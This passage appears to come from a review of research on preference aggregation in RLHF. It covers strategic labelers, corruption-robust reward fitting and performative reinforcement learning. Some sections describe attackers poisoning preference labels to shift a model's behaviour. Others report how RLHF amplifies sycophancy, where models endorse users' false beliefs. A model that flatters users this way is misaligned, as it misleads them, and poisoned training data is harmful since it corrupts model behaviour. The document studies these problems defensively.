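Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the estimation problem and look for strategyproof ways to combine the weights that people report. They keep linear rewards but treat deployment as a series of choices between two given outputs. In voting by issues, people vote on each choice separately, and an extra vote for an output never makes that output less likely to be chosen. Since each vote affects only that choice, people can do no better than to vote for the output they prefer.

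In random dictatorship, a special case, the developer picks a person at random for each choice and follows their preference. In the opening example, labeler 1 already votes for b, so reporting (1, −1) changes nothing. Each output has a 50% chance, and expected welfare is 7/16, between the 1/2 of the honest optimum and the 3/8 that results from the lie. Developers don't need a separate model for each person, because a single model that answers with suitable probabilities can give each person the same expected reward as separate models would, exactly or as nearly as desired.

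Voting by issues avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because each vote is between two outputs. A language model can write far more than two answers to a prompt, and votes on pairs of them may not determine which one to produce.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF approaches voting by issues when labelers always pick the output they prefer and the mix of choices is the same in training and deployment. If each labeler also supplies the same share of the answers on every choice, RLHF approaches a random dictatorship.

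Noisy labelers weaken this defense of RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who would honestly pick an output 73% of the time does better by picking it every time. Developers infer how much people care from the randomness in their choices, so labelers can exaggerate how much they care by choosing less randomly. The outcome gets exponentially closer to a random dictatorship as honest preferences become more decisive.

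The defense also requires the deployed model to choose between outputs with the probabilities implied by the fitted reward. Developers often push the model further towards high rewards. If they deploy only the highest-reward output, even perfectly decisive labelers can manipulate the result. In the email example, the short apology had a Borda score of 70% and the full apology 60%. If 21 of the 60 people who favor the full apology falsely ranked the curt reply above the short apology, the short apology's score would fall to 59.5% and the full apology would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with formalizing this incentive.

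Random dictatorship can still lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group cares a great deal and a nearly indifferent majority leans the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. They didn't find it, and random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the achievable welfare. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt, not in which way they leaned.

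The language-model data come from the Community Alignment dataset and cover 2,387 people. Random dictatorship, RLHF and maximizing average welfare each left some of them worse off than if the developer had tossed a coin for every choice. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevents this but lowers the average. The minimum also depends on the preferences people report, so it presumably gives them a new reason to exaggerate.

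All these welfare figures depend on linear weights fitted to each person's choices. These weights predicted 88% of held-out choices in the kidney data but only 60% in the trolley problems, where guessing would get 50%, so the trolley result is less reliable. The people in Community Alignment made an average of 57 comparisons each, so a developer could not collect anything close to the 100 million in the earlier calculation.

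### Paying for honesty

Payments can let strength of preference count without rewarding exaggeration. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each person for the loss their report causes to others. In the opening example, labeler 1 would pay 1/2 for a lie that gains them 1/4, so they do better by reporting honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes attempts to apply this idea to fine-tuning. It also describes older schemes, such as Bayesian truth serum, that pay people for truthful opinions when nobody can check the right answer.

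Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because these are often impractical. Charging labelers also gives the rich more say, because it measures how much people care by what they will pay. Small bonuses for honesty are more likely to work on careless labelers than on someone determined to change a model's politics.

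## Corrupted data, and environments that change with the deployed policy

Someone determined to change a model's politics might misreport their own preferences and also alter other people's records, as the attacker can in the corruption paper by Mandal and colleagues. Mandal and colleagues assume that the learner is given ε, the largest fraction of records that may be corrupted, and that all genuine labels come from a single true reward.

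### Fitting the reward to the most plausible records

Ordinary fitting is easy to mislead, because a record that strongly contradicts the fitted reward adds a large penalty, and the weights move to reduce it. Mandal and colleagues use trimmed likelihood instead. They look for the weights and the subset of records, a fraction 1 − ε of the total, that make the recorded choices in that subset most probable. Checking every subset would take far too long, so they alternate between selecting and refitting:

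1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Keep the fraction 1 − ε of records that the current weights make most probable.
3. Refit the weights to those records and go back to step 2, stopping when the fit hardly improves.

This alternation may not find the best subset, but its stopping point is provably good enough for the guarantees. On its own, it handles only false labels. An attacker who can also change the outputs could insert a few with extreme features, so the method first estimates how the features normally vary and filters out suspicious records.

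If coverage is uniform, the fitted weights are close to the true ones, and the developer can use the fitted reward in an existing offline learner that tolerates corruption. With weaker coverage, the weights may be far off where data are sparse. The method then builds a confidence set of all weights that explain the data nearly as well as the trimmed fit, with extra slack proportional to ε, and applies pessimism over that set.

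Finding the worst case in that set requires knowing how the best achievable reward changes as the weights change. The existing learner returns only a policy and an estimate of its reward, so the method has to perturb the weights at random, rerun the learner and compare the results, which reduces accuracy. Mandal and colleagues therefore designed a learner that also returns the policy's average features. Since the reward is linear, those features give the rate of change directly.

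| Coverage | Learner | Error grows like | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Existing | about ε | 0.01 |
| Of a target policy | Existing | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Of a target policy, under an additional condition | New | √ε | 0.1 |

The last column leaves out every other factor and makes the first row look better than it is. In that row, "about ε" stands for ε × exp(√log(1/ε)), which is 0.086 when ε is 0.01, only slightly better than 0.1. Uniform coverage has a clear advantage only when corruption is much rarer.

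Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't remove these errors, and the omitted factors can be large. For single responses with 100 features, the √ε bound is about 100 when ε is 1%, ignoring constants and coverage. But rewards in the model lie between −10 and 10, so one policy can be at most 20 worse than another, and the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.04%. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work.

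Corrupted labels affect language models. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), the accuracy of a standard reward model trained on a carefully curated dataset fell from 83.85% to 60.60% as label noise increased. Guessing would get 50%. AI-generated feedback can pass the damage to other models. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a stronger model trained on a weak model's feedback behaved more harmfully as the share of poisoned labels in the weak model's training data rose.

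### When honest dissent looks like corruption

Trimming suits a group that shares one reward, but it can erase a minority's preferences. In an example that is not in the paper, a hundred people compare answers A and B, 95 prefer A, 5 prefer B, and the developer sets ε to 0.05. An ordinary fit puts A's reward ahead by log(95/5), or 2.9. Once the fit favors A, the five labels for B are the least probable, so trimming discards all of them, even though nobody attacked the data. The remaining labels all favor A, and the next fit raises A's lead to the maximum that the method allows.

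A large minority would lose much less. If the split were 60 to 40, trimming would leave 60 against 35, and A's lead would rise only from 0.41 to 0.54.

A better algorithm couldn't solve the problem from these labels alone, because the dataset would look identical if everyone preferred A and an attacker had flipped five labels. The problem gets worse as the suspected share of bad labels grows. *Two Minds Better Than One* cites an estimate that 20–30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, are noisy. A developer who set ε to 0.25 on that basis could discard the preferences of a minority that makes up a quarter of the population. Some of the supposed noise may well be honest disagreement, which pluralistic alignment tries to preserve. Developers who suspect tampering would do better to look for evidence outside the labels, such as signs that one person controls many accounts.

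A self-interested labeler is more limited than this attacker. Labelers control only their own answers, and because they want a particular policy, a developer can try to remove their reason to lie, which wouldn't work on someone who only wants to do damage. But self-interest can affect all labelers at once. If they all exaggerate a little, ε can approach 1, where the corruption bounds are useless. The strategyproof median method was designed for that case. It also fits each labeler separately, so dissenters are still counted, although five in a hundred can't move a median far.

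*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the trimmed fit to several agents that act in a shared environment, each with its own reward. Each record has one label per agent, and the method fits each agent's reward separately, so it doesn't treat disagreement between agents as corruption. It can still discard labels that are unusual for a particular agent.

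The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior, rather than high welfare. The error is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change. It again grows roughly like ε with uniform coverage, and like √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by a single agent. Both algorithms would take impractically long to run, so Nika and colleagues give a faster one for a weaker kind of equilibrium, also with error of order √ε. In this equilibrium, the agents follow a shared random plan and none would gain by opting out beforehand.

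*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses the case where the labels are sound but the mix of prompts changes. Its method trains against the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. In tests on models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, this improved results on unseen datasets, most clearly on reasoning.

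### Amplifying a shared bias

Trimming removes labels that fit badly, so it keeps a bias that most labelers share. Even a small shared bias can matter after training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study models that endorse users' false beliefs. Suppose the starting model does so in 20% of its responses, and each of those responses has a fitted reward 0.5 higher than any response that corrects the user. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(0.5β), where β is again the strength of optimization. The share of endorsing responses rises to 29% when β is 1 and to 75% when β is 5.

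To look for such gaps in real reward models, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions on which the user pushes for a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more responses, the one they kept endorsed the mistake more often on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The prompts were meant to provoke sycophancy, so the 30–40% may not hold for everyday use. The selection test is more informative because it shows that the same optimization can improve or worsen behavior, depending on the reward.

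### Environments that react to the policy

In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy can change the rewards and transitions. A performatively stable policy is the best policy for the environment that its own deployment produces. It can differ from a performatively optimal policy, which earns the most reward after the environment has reacted to it.

Mandal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single state and two actions. The actions could be a music service playing an unfamiliar song or a familiar one. Unfamiliar songs become less appealing as the service plays more of them, but they make familiar songs more enjoyable. If θ is the share of unfamiliar songs, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for an unfamiliar song and 0.5 + 0.2θ for a familiar one.

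| Share of unfamiliar songs | Reward of an unfamiliar song | Reward of a familiar song | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.300 |

The optimal policy plays 25% unfamiliar songs, but it isn't stable. A developer who sees that familiar songs earn higher rewards under this policy switches to playing only those, and the average reward drops to 0.5. Both kinds of song then earn the same reward, so the developer has no reason to switch back.

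In repeated retraining, the developer deploys a policy, observes the new rewards and transitions, finds the policy that would be best if they stayed fixed, and deploys that one. This process may never settle on one policy. Suppose a navigation service divides traffic between two roads, and each road's reward is 1 minus its share of the traffic. If everyone takes the first road, its reward is 0 and the second road's is 1. Retraining sends everyone to the second road, then back to the first, and so on forever.

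Regularization can stop the cycle. Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared frequencies with which the policy visits each combination of state and action. The penalty discourages putting everything on one option. In the traffic example, the new share on the first road becomes

1/2 + (1 − 2 × old share)/(2λ).

With λ = 2, a share of 100% changes to 25%, then 63%, 44% and 53%, approaching an even split. With λ below 1, each correction overshoots by more than the last until the service again sends everyone down one road.

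Their general theorem guarantees convergence to a stable policy of the penalized problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2s_r + 5S s_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

Here S is the number of states, s_r and s_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions react to a change in the policy, and γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current step's. If λ is twice this threshold and γ is 0.9, the visiting frequencies come within 0.01 of the stable ones after about 30 deployments.

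With 10 states, γ = 0.9, s_r = 0.01 and transitions that don't react at all, the threshold for λ is about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 10 in total, so a penalty of that size would outweigh any difference in reward. But in grid-world experiments with the same γ, retraining converged with λ = 1 when the other agents adjusted smoothly, and failed when they reacted abruptly. The theorem probably requires far more regularization than many environments need. Mandal and colleagues also show that, with a suitable λ, the loss from settling for a stable policy shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less responsive.

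*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the result to environments with very many states that a modest number of features can describe. Its condition on λ depends on the features instead of the number of states. It also requires transitions to react only weakly to the deployed policy, however strong the penalty is.

### Retraining on corrupted data

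A developer who retrains after every deployment also gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the data each time. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies the case where up to a fraction ε of each round's records contain false rewards or next states. The learner improves its policy in small steps, each based on an average over records. To protect the part of that calculation that uses rewards, it finds the median of each component and averages only the fraction 1 − ε of values closest to it, so an extreme false reward does no more harm than a moderate one.

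With this change, retraining gets close to a stable policy and stays there. The remaining distance grows like √ε, apart from terms that don't depend on ε. Whether a better method could reduce that distance is an open question.

Pollatos and colleagues tested the method in an 8 × 8 grid where a cell's reward fell the more often the policy visited it, but the transitions did not depend on the policy. With 1% of records corrupted, ordinary averaging made the policy swing from round to round, and larger false rewards caused larger swings. The robust version barely changed. Raising the corrupted share hurt both methods. These runs used λ = 0.001, far below the level the theorem requires, so they show that the method can work outside the proven range but don't test the guarantee. If the rewards came from different people, the robust version's trimming could also discard data from users whose experience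 was unusual.

### Beyond stable policies

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) aims to find the optimal policy directly. Repeated retraining doesn't account for how changing the policy will change the environment. The paper's algorithm measures the effect of a policy change, including the environment's response, by deploying slightly different policies and comparing their rewards. In the music example, a service that plays only familiar songs could try 10% unfamiliar ones, see the average rise from 0.5 to 0.516, and keep increasing the share of unfamiliar songs.

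They prove that this reaches a policy as close to optimal as desired in polynomial time, provided that the environment reacts smoothly to the deployed policy and the regularization is strong enough to outweigh that reaction. "Optimal" here includes a bonus for randomness, so strong regularization changes the goal as well as making it reachable. Another drawback is that each trial deployment affects the real environment.

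An environment may instead change abruptly. Suppose action x gives a reward of 0 and action y gives 1 whenever the policy chooses x at least half the time, and the rewards are reversed otherwise. No single policy is stable, because each chooses the better action at most half the time and would do better in its own environment by always choosing it. But a developer could toss a coin before each episode to decide between a policy that chooses x 50% of the time and one that chooses it 49% of the time. This mixture gets an average reward of 0.495, and any fixed alternative would get 0.5 in the same two environments, so switching would gain only 0.005.

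Farina and Perdomo showed that such mixtures suffice for prediction problems, where a deployed model changes the data. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) finds that they don't always suffice when the policy also affects transitions. For example, suppose an agent faces two steps in a row, each with one safe action and one fatal one. In half of the deployments the first action is safe at both steps, and in the other half the second action is. An agent that chooses at random with equal probability at each step survives a quarter of the time. If it always takes the first action at one step and still chooses randomly at the other, its survival rate stays at a quarter, but always taking the first action at both steps raises it to a half.

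The even policy is locally stable, which means only that any gain from a small change is negligible relative to the size of the change. For example, choosing the first action 51% of the time at both steps raises survival from 25% to just 25.01%. But the policy isn't globally stable, because the larger change helps much more. Mandal constructs an environment of this kind in which, for every mixture, some alternative policy would do noticeably better. Local stability, by contrast, needs no assumption about how the environment reacts, and his algorithm approaches it at a rate of 1/√T after T deployments. For 10 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1, out of a possible 10, after about 35,000 deployments.

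For global stability, Mandal assumes that all transition probabilities stay within a distance p of a fixed reference. A second algorithm then brings the gap down to γp/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, that is 9 out of a possible 10, which is a very weak guarantee. He also proves that when the learner sees only a limited number of trajectories, no algorithm can always do better than γp/(8(1 − γ)), about 0.01 here. The true limit could lie anywhere between these two bounds.

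None of these performative papers models human preference labels, and they mention chatbots and news recommenders only as motivation. Applying their results to users whose preferences shift is therefore an extension, and it raises a problem that their definitions don't cover. Suppose 70% of users prefer detailed answers after getting used to a detailed assistant, and 70% prefer brief answers after getting used to a brief one. Both styles are then stable for a developer who follows the majority, and new comparisons would favor whichever style came first. To find out whether users would have been happier with the other style, the developer would also need comparisons from people who had used it.
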